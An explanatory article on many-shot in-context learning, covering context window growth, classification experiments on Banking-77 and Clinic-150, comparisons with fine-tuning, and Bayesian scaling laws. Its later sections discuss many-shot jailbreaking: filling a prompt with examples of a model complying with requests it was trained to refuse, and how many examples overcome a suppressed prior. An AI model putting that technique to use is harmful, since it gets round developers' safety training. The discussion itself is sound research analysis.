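# Many-shot in-context learning: what happens when a prompt holds hundreds or thousands of examples

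## What a many-shot prompt is

Many-shot in-context learning gets a language model to do a task by placing hundreds or thousands of solved examples in its prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, do not change. Prompts for early large language models had room for only a few dozen examples, perhaps a hundred if they were short, and this approach was usually called few-shot learning. Some models now accept prompts about five hundred times as long, so an entire data set that was once used only for training can fit in a single prompt.

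Sorting messages into categories makes a simple illustration. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested models on Banking-77, a collection of questions from bank customers in 77 categories. A miniature of their prompt, with plainer field names, looks like this:

```
Question: How long will my payment be pending?
Label: pending card payment

Question: My physical card is not working
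Label: card not working

Question: i cant seem to activate card
Label: activate my card

Question: I didn't set up a direct debit payment on my account.
Label:
```

A language model continues text, and whatever it writes after the last "Label:" counts as its answer. Nothing in the prompt states the task. The model has to pick up from three solved questions that the answer should be a short name for the customer's problem. Each solved question is an example; papers also call it a demonstration or a shot. Three are very few here. None of the three labels fits the fourth question, so the right one must be among the 74 that the prompt never mentions, and the model would need luck to hit on the exact wording. (Bertsch and colleagues got round this in most of their runs by letting the model write only valid labels.)

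Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) call this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3. They chose terms that leave open whether the model learns a new task when it reads the prompt or recognises one from its training. Either way, the examples have an effect only while they are in the prompt, so the next prompt has to include them again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens this to a loss of long-term memory.

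Fine-tuning is the natural alternative to a many-shot prompt because both can use the same thousand labelled questions. This older method trains the model further, which changes its weights. A fine-tuned model needs only the new question in its prompt, but somebody has to run the training and keep a separate model for the task. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. It leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product, so the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin side of B and A is 8 (the setting Bertsch and colleagues used), training adjusts about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

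The usual score for comparing them is accuracy, the share of test questions that the model answers correctly. Accuracy is easy to read but rather coarse. Bertsch and colleagues drew 250 test questions from each data set, so each question is worth 0.4 points, and at an accuracy of 88% sampling alone gives a standard error of about two points. Some papers instead use negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer, so lower is better. Suppose that more examples raise the probability of the right label from 0.01 to 0.4, while a wrong label has a probability of 0.5. The model still picks the wrong label, so accuracy does not change, but the negative log-likelihood, in natural logarithms, falls from 4.6 to 0.9.

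A model's prior for an answer is the probability that it gives that answer before it sees any examples. For a message about a broken card, the label "card not working" probably has a high prior, so examples that confirm it change little. If the examples used that label for stolen cards instead, they would have to outweigh the prior before the model would follow them. Models also have priors over tasks and kinds of behaviour.

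Attention is the operation that lets the examples in a prompt influence the model's answer to the new question. Models process text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It scores the current token's query against the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. A token in the new question can therefore draw heavily on one example and hardly at all on the others. The drawback is that doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, because the model compares each token with every earlier one.

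A system can avoid repeating some of that work by storing the examples' keys and values in a key-value cache and reusing them for each question that follows the same examples. This is possible because an example's keys and values depend only on the example and the text before it. It works only if the examples come first and stay the same, so selecting new examples for each question means computing their keys and values again. The cache takes up memory in proportion to the length of the prompt.

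### How many examples fit

A context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Dividing it by the average length of an example gives a first estimate of how many examples a prompt can hold. Bertsch and colleagues list average example lengths and training-set sizes for their data sets, and the other columns below are calculated from these figures.

| Data set | Task | Tokens per example | Fit in 2,048 tokens | Fit in 128,000 tokens | Training examples | Tokens for all of them |
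|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TREC | questions, 6 categories | 22.7 | 90 | 5,600 | 5,452 | 124,000 |
| NLU | conversational requests, 68 categories | 20.7 | 99 | 6,200 | 19,286 | 399,000 |
| Banking-77 | bank customers' questions, 77 categories | 27.4 | 75 | 4,700 | 10,003 | 274,000 |
| Clinic-150 | requests in several domains, 151 categories | 22.3 | 92 | 5,700 | 15,250 | 340,000 |
| SAMSum | summaries of text-message conversations | 167.9 | 12 | 760 | 14,732 | 2,470,000 |

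A 2,048-token prompt is too short to hold one example of each Banking-77 category. A 128,000-token prompt holds about 4,700 examples, roughly 60 per category, and a one-million-token window has room for all 10,003 with almost three quarters of the space left over. *You don't need long context* (2026) uses "long" only for contexts of about 256,000 tokens or more, so even the full Banking-77 set only just counts as long.

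These estimates overstate how many examples fit. Bertsch and colleagues counted the Banking-77 examples that fit in their models' context windows and found 100 in 4,096 tokens and 838 in about 32,000, or about 40 tokens per example. Their averages leave out the longest 1% of examples, but that alone would hardly explain the gap. At 40 tokens each, about 3,200 examples fit in 128,000 tokens, and the whole training set takes about 400,000, which still fits in a million-token window.

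Each example in SAMSum is a whole conversation with a summary, so only about 760 fit in 128,000 tokens, and the full set would fill a million-token window more than twice. "Many" therefore has no fixed threshold. It means hundreds or thousands of examples when the texts are short, but a few dozen may count when each example runs to pages. The literature also uses the term loosely. *Agentic Large Language Models* applies "many-shot learning" to conventional training on large data sets, where no examples go into a prompt.

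### From 2,048 tokens to a million

GPT-3 had a context window of 2,048 tokens. Brown and colleagues filled it with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100, and on most tasks more examples gave better results. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy was 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with as many as would fit. The window was too small to show where the gains would end.

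In *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2023) estimate that a 2,048-token window holds at most about 32 examples in practice. They built a model, EVALM, that can take more. It reduces computation by attending in full detail only to nearby tokens and compressing distant text into summaries. Its position markers repeat in a cycle, so a token far beyond the training length still gets a marker used in training. They trained EVALM on sequences of 8,192 tokens and ran it on up to 256,000. They also stored the processed examples and reused them across test questions, an early case of caching for this purpose.

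They then tried between 1 and 2,000 examples on ten data sets, picking the best number for each on held-out questions. The larger EVALM, with 1.3 billion parameters (weights), averaged 57.0% accuracy, and its best results came at 152 examples on average. OPT, a conventional model of the same size with a 2,048-token window, averaged 55.3% with 14 examples. A further version of EVALM, which had extra training on long sequences of instructions and answers, reached 59.4% with 269. The paper's headline gain of 4.1 points compares this last version with OPT, so the longer prompt alone accounts for at most 1.7 points. The other 2.4 points came with the extra training, which changed the model's weights. Similar training on shorter sequences did not help OPT, which fell to 54.8%. This suggests that the training helped EVALM by teaching it to use long prompts.

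Accuracy did not keep rising as more examples were added. On TREC, the accuracy of a smaller EVALM without the many-example training peaked within 128 examples, about 2,000 tokens, and then fell quickly. With that training on the longest sequences, accuracy rose until 768 examples, about 15,000 tokens, and dropped sharply at around 20,000 tokens. The model could accept 256,000 tokens but made good use of less than a tenth of them. Li and colleagues suspect this was because the model was small and had difficulty with prompts longer than its training sequences. Both explanations are plausible, and both make EVALM a weak guide to models hundreds of times larger.

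Long context windows soon reached ordinary commercial models. Google's *Long context*, a guide for developers, traces the growth from 8,000 tokens to 32,000, 128,000, and then one million with Gemini. Google's *What is a long context window?*, about Gemini 1.5 Pro, reports ten million in internal research. The guide highlights a test with Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers. Given a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences in the prompt, Gemini translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. The sentences are examples in the sense used here, but the grammar and dictionary are not, so this is only partly a many-shot result.

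Researchers began studying many-shot prompts as a distinct subject in 2024. *AdapShot* (2026) credits Agarwal and others at Google DeepMind with the first systematic investigation. They found substantial gains from hundreds of examples and explored two variants that reduce the need for human-labelled data. In the same year, Bertsch and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Tel Aviv worked mainly with smaller open models. They discuss a concurrent study by Tianle Li and others that identified tasks where a longer prompt did not reliably help, so researchers have disagreed from the start about whether more examples are better.

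By 2026, context windows of a million tokens had become common. *The million token models*, a newsletter article by aicentral, counts five leading models that reached that size in one quarter early that year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can fill at most 922,000. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists one million for every model, including the cheapest, Haiku 5.5. At least one company, Subquadratic, goes further. Its *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) claims four million tokens, enough for the whole of SAMSum.

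A model's advertised context window limits how much text it accepts but is a poor guide to how well it uses that text. Google's guide warns that Gemini finds a single fact in a long text very reliably but loses accuracy when it has to find several. aicentral reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on a test of tracking details across a million tokens, while a Gemini model with the same advertised window scored 26.3%. These results are a reason for caution because a many-shot prompt may require a model to use hundreds of parts of the text at once, though a model may fail at either looking up facts or learning a task from examples without failing at the other.

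Context length is therefore no longer the obstacle for short examples, and experiments since 2023 have tested how models use the extra space. EVALM got worse after several hundred examples, while Bertsch and colleagues still saw gains past 2,000, so it matters which tasks and models keep improving, and why. A larger set is more likely to contain a near match for the new question, which could help a model even if it learns nothing general, or the model might infer a rule from the whole set. Sending a quarter of a million tokens with each question also adds cost, even with a cache. And instead of labelled bank queries, someone could fill the prompt with thousands of examples of a model complying with requests that its developers trained it to refuse.

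## Classifying short texts with thousands of examples, and the comparison with fine-tuning

Classifying short texts is a favourable test for many-shot prompts because thousands of examples fit in the context window and every answer is clearly right or wrong. Bertsch and colleagues (NAACL 2025) measured how much accuracy rises as the prompt grows, and tested whether fine-tuning on the same examples works better.

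They used the four classification sets listed earlier and a fifth, TREC-fine, which has the same questions as TREC but 50 narrow labels instead of 6 broad ones. They also used SAMSum to check a task with free-form answers. All the main models had about 7 billion parameters. Three were versions of Meta's Llama-2: the original, with a window of 4,096 tokens, and two that other groups had trained further to accept 32,000 and 80,000 tokens. The other two were Mistral-7B-v0.2, from the French company Mistral, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

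For each data set, Bertsch and colleagues shuffled the training examples into ten random orders and filled prompts from the start of each, so a prompt with 1,000 examples includes all the examples in the 100-example prompt from the same order. They averaged the scores over the ten orders, which reduces the effect of chance in the choice of examples but not in the choice of test questions, because all ten runs used the same 250.

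To restrict answers to valid labels, they added a large constant at each generation step to the scores of tokens that could continue a valid label. Without this restriction, the Llama-2 models scored lower, especially on datasets with many labels, but accuracy rose with the number of examples in much the same way.

### What the extra examples add

Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the accuracy of the 80,000-token Llama-2 by an average of 36.8 points across the five classification sets. The largest gain was 50.8 points. The table gives each model's best accuracy in percent, at whatever number of examples produced it. The last column gives the number of examples at which the 80,000-token Llama-2 first reached 95% of its best accuracy.

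| Data set | Labels | Llama-2, 4k | Llama-2, 32k | Llama-2, 80k | Mistral | Qwen2.5 | Examples for 95% of best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 90.0 | 87.3 | 94.7 | 75 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 72.7 | 83.4 | 500 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 86.4 | 88.6 | 500 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 82.4 | 88.1 | 86.8 | 88.6 | 750 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 | 90.6 | 93.2 | 1,000 |

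Choosing the number of examples with the best test score overstates the models' accuracy, but only slightly, since accuracy with a full context window was never more than 2.3 points below the best.

Datasets with many labels gained the most from longer context windows. Between the 4,096-token Llama-2 and the 80,000-token version, the best score rose by 8 points on TREC, 28 on Clinic-150 and 32 on Banking-77. TREC and TREC-fine give the cleanest comparison because they contain the same questions and differ only in their labels. The model came close to its best score after 75 examples on TREC, which has 6 labels, but needed 500 on TREC-fine, which has 50.

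Much of this depends on which labels appear in the prompt. If all labels were equally common, ten random examples would on average cover 84% of TREC's labels, but only 12% of Banking-77's and 6% of Clinic-150's. A hundred examples would cover 73% of the Banking-77 labels and 49% of the Clinic-150 labels. When the right label is missing from the prompt, the model can still choose it under the restriction on answers, but has no example of how people phrase that request.

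Label coverage can't be the whole explanation. With 500 examples from Banking-77, each label appeared six or seven times on average. The 80,000-token Llama-2 scored 80.0% at that point, and more examples raised its accuracy by another eight points. Further examples of a label may help the model distinguish it from similar labels, or they may make it more likely that the prompt contains a close match to the new question. Bertsch and colleagues favour the second explanation, based on a test that blocked attention between distant examples.

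Bertsch and colleagues also removed a random half of the labels, which reduced the number of options without changing the subject matter. The 80,000-token Llama-2 then reached the 95% mark after filling 23% of its window instead of 50% on Clinic-150, and 29% instead of 43% on Banking-77. On TREC-fine, it needed more of the window, 32% instead of 25%. So the number of labels matters a good deal, but so does something else, which they did not identify.

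The labels in these data sets have meaningful names, so a model's priors already favour many of the right answers. *Learning how to Forget* (2026), a paper on making attention more efficient for long texts, removes this help by replacing the names with numbers. A model can then learn what label 41 means only from the examples that carry it. The numbered version is a purer test of learning from the prompt, and its scores are not comparable with those from the original.

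Summaries also improved, though less visibly. Bertsch and colleagues scored them with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar a summary is to a human-written one. The best score was 79.8 for the original Llama-2 and 81.2 for the 80,000-token version, and the gains continued up to at least 250 examples.

The method works at least moderately well on all these tasks. Bertsch and colleagues left out two data sets from the concurrent study by Tianle Li and others: TacRED, where accuracy already fell between 1 and 10 examples, and Discovery, where it stayed near zero throughout. They reasoned that a model that cannot do a task with ten examples may have some other problem, but leaving these sets out means the average gain describes only tasks that suit the method. Results also depend on the model. In the earlier experiments by Li and colleagues, a version of OPT with only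 350 million parameters got its best score from a single example on six of ten data sets.

### Larger models level off sooner

Models with 7 billion parameters were small even in 2024, so Bertsch and colleagues also tested two of that year's strongest long-context models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They gave each model 50 to 3,000 examples from Clinic-150. Accuracy kept rising past the usual few-shot number of examples but flattened early, and they concluded that even 1,000 examples may bring diminishing returns on a task this simple.

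Unlike in the main experiment, both models could write any answer, because Claude's interface did not allow answers to be restricted. With few examples, some of their mistakes were labels that do not exist. More examples taught them the valid names, which may explain part of the gain. The share of invalid labels kept falling after accuracy levelled off, so most of the newly valid answers were presumably still wrong. A useful control would have been a prompt with a plain list of the 151 labels, which supplies the same names in far fewer tokens.

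Bertsch and colleagues tested each number of examples only once here, on 250 questions, so differences of two or three points between neighbouring results mean little. The flattening is plausible because a strong model already recognises most of these requests from their wording and has less to learn from the examples. Newer models than these two probably have even less to learn.

### Fine-tuning on the same examples

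To compare with training, Bertsch and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on varying numbers of examples from each data set, both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. In both cases, they replaced the usual output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a classification head, a small layer that produces one score for each category. The category with the highest score is the answer, so this model cannot produce an invalid label either.

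When examples were fairly scarce, the prompt generally beat LoRA. On most datasets, LoRA never matched the best many-shot prompt, even with more examples. Full fine-tuning reached the highest accuracy of all on most datasets once it had many times more examples than the prompt could hold. Someone with 15,000 labelled questions and a context window that fits 2,000 therefore has a good reason to fine-tune. A fine-tuned model is also cheaper to run, and Bertsch and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 where running costs matter most.

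The exception was Clinic-150, where neither kind of fine-tuning ever beat prompting with the same number of examples. Bertsch and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's 151 labels, because a classifier with more labels needs more training data. A thousand examples provide between six and seven per label, and the classification head has to learn a separate set of weights for each label from them. The prompted model can also use the label's name, which appears next to each example, and a name like "meal suggestion" largely describes the category.

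In *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts of about 90,000 tokens. The table shows percent accuracy for a fixed many-shot prompt, LoRA on the same examples, and LoRA on the full training set.

| Data set | Labels | Examples in prompt | Prompt | LoRA, same examples | LoRA, full training set |
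|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TREC | 6 | 3,150 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 3,000 | 88 | 83 | 89 |
| NLU | 68 | 3,450 | 89 | 82 | 87 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 2,400 | 91 | 81 | 91 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 3,000 | 92 | 74 | 89 |

At equal data, the prompt's lead over fine-tuning grows steadily with the number of labels, from zero on TREC to 18 points on Clinic-150. With the full training sets, LoRA averaged 90.4%, about the same as the prompt's 91.2%. The table closely matches the earlier findings but does not independently confirm them, because Bertsch and two of her co-authors also worked on this paper and reused the same fine-tuning recipe, including the classification head.

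### How fair the comparison was

Part of that procedure favoured fine-tuning. Bertsch and colleagues trained for 30 passes over the data, measured accuracy on the test questions after each pass, and kept the best result. They point out that choosing by test score inflates the fine-tuned model's accuracy, so it is more convincing when prompting still scores higher.

A new classification head, however, starts with no information about what the labels mean, while the prompted model has their full names. Bertsch and colleagues narrowed this gap by initializing each category's weights with the original output layer's weights for the first token of its label. This helped when examples were few, but it only partly replaces the full name, because two labels that begin with the same token start with identical weights.

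They also tuned the training settings, such as the learning rate, on Banking-77 alone. Results from Xiao and colleagues suggest that this may have mattered. With Llama-2 and prompts of 30,000 tokens, LoRA was one point behind the prompt on Banking-77, but 11 behind on NLU, which has fewer labels, and 26 behind on Clinic-150. With Llama 3.1 and three times as many Banking-77 examples, LoRA's accuracy on that set rose only from 80% to 81%. A newer model with triple the data should have gained more, and one likely reason it didn't is that the settings chosen for Llama-2 suited it badly.

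*You Only Fine-tune Once* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from LoRA without a head. The study trained Mistral-7B-v0.3 on each data set separately to write the label as text, as a prompted model does. With about 4,000 examples, the model reached 97.8% on Clinic-150. The LoRA model of Xiao and colleagues got 89% from the full training set, which is nearly four times as large. The base models differ, and the test questions may differ too, but a nine-point gain with less training data is large. Without any fine-tuning, the same Mistral model reached 90.8% from a many-shot prompt.

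The classification head therefore probably explains part of the lead that prompts had on Clinic-150. It may not explain all of it, because the fine-tuned Mistral had about 4,000 examples, while a 32,000-token prompt holds at most about 1,500. A comparison with equal numbers of examples, a fine-tuned model that writes its labels as text, and settings tuned for each data set would settle how much the head contributed.

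Other comparisons have worse problems. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests both methods on artificial languages with exact rules. It criticizes earlier work for comparing small fine-tuned models with larger prompted ones, and lists studies that fine-tuned for only one to five passes over the data. Bertsch and colleagues avoided both problems by using models of the same size and fine-tuning for 30 passes.

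On other tasks, fine-tuning can overtake prompting with far fewer examples. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that three examples in a prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000 instances. As the data grew, fine-tuning kept improving while the prompted models got worse, dropping sharply beyond 900 examples. The models tested included Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which both handled thousands of labelled questions well in the experiments above. The kind of task is therefore a more likely cause of the difference than the model.

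### Training a model to use many examples

Prompting and fine-tuning can also work together. A developer can fine-tune a model on many tasks rather than one, with long lists of examples in the prompt, so that it gets better at using such lists, and then give it a new task by prompt alone. He et al. call this many-shot in-context fine-tuning. They trained Mistral-7B-v0.3 with LoRA on about 30 data sets and tested it on 14 others, including Clinic-150 and Banking-77. Each training sequence held as many examples as would fit in 32,000 tokens, an average of 212.

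The obvious way to train on such a sequence is to score only the last answer, with everything before it as the prompt. That is wasteful, because the model processes 32,000 tokens to learn from one label. He and colleagues scored every answer in the sequence. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the inputs and y₁, y₂ and so on their answers, the quantity to minimise is

L = − Σₖ log p(yₖ | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ₋₁, yₖ₋₁, xₖ)

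The first term of the loss trains the model to answer with no examples, the tenth with nine, and the last with a couple of hundred, all in one pass. The loss covers only the answers. A variant that also trained the model to predict the inputs did worse.

The next table shows the best accuracy in percent. All rows except the last use many-shot prompts, and the middle rows differ in the number of examples in their training prompts.

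| Training of Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Clinic-150 | Banking-77 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 90.8 | 55.8 |
| Other tasks, no examples in the prompt | 88.6 | 84.0 |
| Other tasks, five examples | 96.1 | 87.2 |
| Other tasks, as many examples as fit | 97.5 | 89.8 |
| Separate LoRA model for each data set | 97.8 | 91.2 |

One general model comes within 0.3 points of a specialised one on Clinic-150 and within 1.4 on Banking-77. (The paper's text gives 96.8% for Clinic-150, but the results table lists that figure for the variant that scores only the last answer.) The general model falls about 0.7 points short on both question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

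Most of the rise from 55.8% to 89.8% on Banking-77 has little to do with many-shot training. Training on other tasks with no examples in the prompt already brought the model to 84.0%. The starting point of 55.8% is also suspiciously low. Bertsch and colleagues got 86.8% from the previous version of the same model when they restricted it to valid labels, so the untrained model here may have lost many points by wording its answers wrongly. The fairer measure of many-shot training is the gain from five examples to as many as fit, which is 2.6 points on Banking-77 and 1.4 on Clinic-150.

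The skill seems to carry over between kinds of task. When He and colleagues removed every classification set from the training data, accuracy on the two test sets fell by no more than half a point. But with fewer than about 200 examples in the prompt, this model did worse than one with no extra training. They estimate that the general training takes about 70 hours, compared with about one hour for a separate LoRA model, so it saves training time only for someone with more than 70 tasks.

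Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *More is not always better?*, instead trained a model to stop accuracy from levelling off and then declining as examples are added. They blame the decline partly on the standard training objective and partly on noise that builds up as the prompt grows. Their method adds a term meant to keep the model's many-shot performance above its performance with no examples, and it reweights individual examples during training to limit the damage from noisy ones. They report significant improvements, including on tasks outside the training data. The prompts in their 50-task collection contain at most 350 examples and 8,000 tokens, far short of those Bertsch and colleagues used.

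How a developer picks the examples for this kind of training matters. *Contrast Matters* (2026) compares the two usual choices, random examples and examples similar to the question, on translation, on turning questions into database queries, and on converting sentences in several languages into formal representations. A model trained with random examples later gained little from closely related ones in its prompt. When the training examples were similar, the model copied their answers too readily and did worse on questions that had no similar example in the prompt. He and colleagues chose their examples at random, so their model may make poor use of similar ones. *Contrast Matters* proposes mixing similar and dissimilar examples, both within a prompt and from one training batch to the next, which kept accuracy up whether or not the prompt contained an example close to the question.

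## How accuracy grows with the number of examples, and how examples outweigh prior beliefs

On most of the classification sets, accuracy rose steeply over the first few hundred examples and then levelled off. A formula for that curve would let a developer test a model with ten examples and estimate whether a thousand would be worth using. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared three general-purpose formulas with a fourth that they derived from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. This formula includes the model's prior as a parameter, so it also predicts how many examples it takes to change the model's default behaviour.

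All four describe the probability of the right answer, which can rise while accuracy stands still.

### Three general-purpose curves

The three general-purpose curves give the negative log-likelihood L after n examples:

power law: L(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

bounded power law: L(n) = C·(1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + K

logistic: L(n) = C / (1 + (n/n₀)^α) + K

(The paper's summary table puts a minus sign on the logistic exponent. The fitting formula in its appendix has none, and with a positive C only that version falls as n grows.)

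K is the level the loss approaches as the number of examples grows without limit, C sets how far the loss can fall, and α sets how fast it falls. With C = 2 and α = 0.5, the part of the loss above K is 2 after one example, 1 after four and 0.5 after sixteen, so each halving takes four times as many examples. Other researchers have also fitted power laws to predictions of number sequences.

At n = 0 the power law gives an infinite loss, which means a probability of zero for the right answer. This is wrong for almost any real task, since models usually have some chance of answering correctly without examples. The other two curves avoid this by adding a number of examples, n₀, and they change little while n is well below it. Arora and colleagues took both power laws from a 2024 study of many-shot jailbreaking by Anil and others, and added the logistic because it is the standard example of a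 curve that levels off at both ends.

### Deriving the Bayesian law

Suppose that a model's prediction is a weighted average over M possible tasks, T₁ to T_M. Before any examples, task m has weight ρₘ, its prior. Each task also gives every possible example x a probability p(x | Tₘ). After the examples x₁ to xₙ, Bayes' theorem sets the weight of task m to

p(Tₘ | x₁, …, xₙ) = ρₘ · p(x₁ | Tₘ) ··· p(xₙ | Tₘ) / Σⱼ ρⱼ · p(x₁ | Tⱼ) ··· p(xₙ | Tⱼ)

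The numerator multiplies a task's prior probability by the probability of each example under that task, and the denominator makes the weights add up to one. The prediction for the next example is the average of the tasks' predictions, using these weights.

This still depends on which examples the prompt contains. To get a curve that depends only on their number, Arora and colleagues assume that all the examples are alike, so that each has the same probability Pₘ under task m. The long product then shrinks to Pₘⁿ, and the predicted probability of the next example is

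p(n) = Σₘ ρₘ·Pₘ^(n+1) / Σₘ ρₘ·Pₘ^n

No real prompt is like that. Some examples are informative and others nearly repeat what came before. The power law ignores these differences as well, since n is its only input, but the Bayesian law at least has a parameter that can absorb some of them. Arora and colleagues multiply n by a fitted efficiency E, which lets an example count for more or less than one full update. With two tasks, the law becomes

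p(n) = (ρ₁·P₁^(En+1) + ρ₂·P₂^(En+1)) / (ρ₁·P₁^(En) + ρ₂·P₂^(En))

Here ρ₁ is the prior of the task the examples show, and ρ₂ is the prior of the alternative task. P₁ is the probability of the examples' answers under the first task, and P₂ is their probability under the second.

Suppose a prompt's examples use an unusual labelling scheme with a prior of 0.01. The answers in the examples have a probability of 0.6 under that scheme and 0.3 under the usual one, and the efficiency is 1.

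| Examples | Weight of the shown task | Predicted probability | Negative log-likelihood |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.303 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0.244 | 0.373 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.912 | 0.574 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | 0.600 | 0.51 |

Each example doubles the odds of the shown task, because 0.6 is twice 0.3. The odds start at 1 to 99, pass 1 to 1 between the sixth and seventh examples, and exceed 10,000 to 1 by the twentieth. The predicted probability therefore rises slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all. Two examples raise it only from 0.303 to 0.312, and a developer who stopped there could easily conclude that examples don't help. A power law has no slow start, so the two curves differ most over the first few examples.

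If the prior odds are cut tenfold, from 1:99 to 1:990, each example still doubles them, so making up the difference takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, more examples. The curve moves 3.3 examples to the right and ends at the same height, because the final height, P₁, does not depend on the prior. Even a thousandfold cut adds only about ten examples. Methods that suppress a behaviour by making it less likely at the outset can therefore be overcome with relatively few extra examples. Instruction tuning seems to work this way in Arora and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Llama.

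The figure of 3.3 depends on the chosen numbers. A tenfold cut takes ln(10) / (E·ln(P₁/P₂)) examples, so if the alternative task gave the answers a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.3, it would take 12.6. The efficiency, E, matters even more. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, fitted values of E range from 1.54 on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, down to 0.026 on a questionnaire about narcissism. At an efficiency of 0.026, the 3.3 examples become about 130.

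### How well the curves fit

Arora and colleagues first tested the four laws on small transformers, with up to 16 layers, that they trained from scratch. They generated the training text from five hidden Markov models, used equally often. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. Each test prompt was a series of short sequences from one of the five processes, and they scored the transformers on the probability they assigned to the correct last symbol of each sequence. Only transformers with at least three layers learned from the examples.

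The measure of fit is the root-mean-square error divided by the average probability, so 0.05 means a typical error of 5% of that average. When fitted to the whole curve, all four laws had errors of 0.027 or 0.028. Predicting the rest of the curve from its beginning is harder. The first row below gives the paper's averages, and the other rows give averages calculated from its results for each model depth.

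| Share of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power law | Bounded power law | Logistic |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.114 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian law was ahead when the least data was available, but the power law had caught up by 10% of the curve. The Bayesian law's advantage also depended on a simplification. With five tasks, the full law needs a separate probability for every pair of tasks. Arora and colleagues reduced this to two probabilities per task, one for its own examples and one for the other tasks' examples. The full version fitted whole curves slightly better, with an error of 0.027, but its error when extrapolating from the first 5% was 0.182, the worst of all. It had so many free parameters that it could fit the beginning of the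 curve in ways that did not hold for the rest.

The fitted priors were roughly equal for the five processes, which is a separate check on the fit because the training data contained equal amounts of each. Fitted efficiency generally rose with the length of the examples, as expected, since a longer example gives more evidence about the process that produced it.

The Bayesian law has no clear advantage on real models. Arora and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on six data sets: two of reasoning questions, three personality questionnaires and one of harmful requests. They filled context windows of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and dropped the last tenth, where many models got worse. The average error was 0.160 for the logistic, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power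 law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the Bayesian law's error was significantly higher than the logistic's.

The whole gap in average error between the Bayesian law and the power law comes from one result, Gemma 7B on the harmful requests, where the Bayesian law's error was 0.42 and the power law's was 0.63. Both laws average 0.156 on the other 41 combinations of model and data set. The errors also vary widely. On the personality questionnaires, the Bayesian law missed the curves of Llama 3.1 405B by less than 2%, while on the harmful requests every law missed the curve of Gemma 2B by more than the curve's average height.

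These tests fitted whole curves, so they don't show whether a developer can forecast a real model's results from a handful of examples. They also provide little evidence about how the models learn. With two tasks, the weight of the shown task is 1 / (1 + (ρ₂/ρ₁)·(P₂/P₁)^(En)), a logistic curve that is S-shaped in n. The rival logistic is S-shaped in the logarithm of n, and only very clean data can distinguish the two. Arora and colleagues conclude only that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning, because laws with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

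### Evidence that builds up more slowly

In the Bayesian law, the hundredth example shifts the odds by the same factor as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, drop that assumption. They model the logarithm of the odds in favour of the demonstrated behaviour as

log odds = b + γ·N^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b the prior log odds, γ the strength of the evidence, and α a discount. With α = 0 each example counts equally, as in Arora and colleagues' law. With α above 0, later examples add less and less.

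With the discount, a low prior takes many more examples to overcome. In the earlier case, the prior odds were 1 to 99 and the first example doubled them. If α is 0.5, the odds become even after 44 examples instead of between six and seven. With prior odds of 1 to 990, they become even after 99. The tenfold cut therefore adds 55 examples instead of 3.3, and a further tenfold cut would add more still. Enough examples can still overcome a lowered prior, but lowering it is a much better defence than the simpler law implies.

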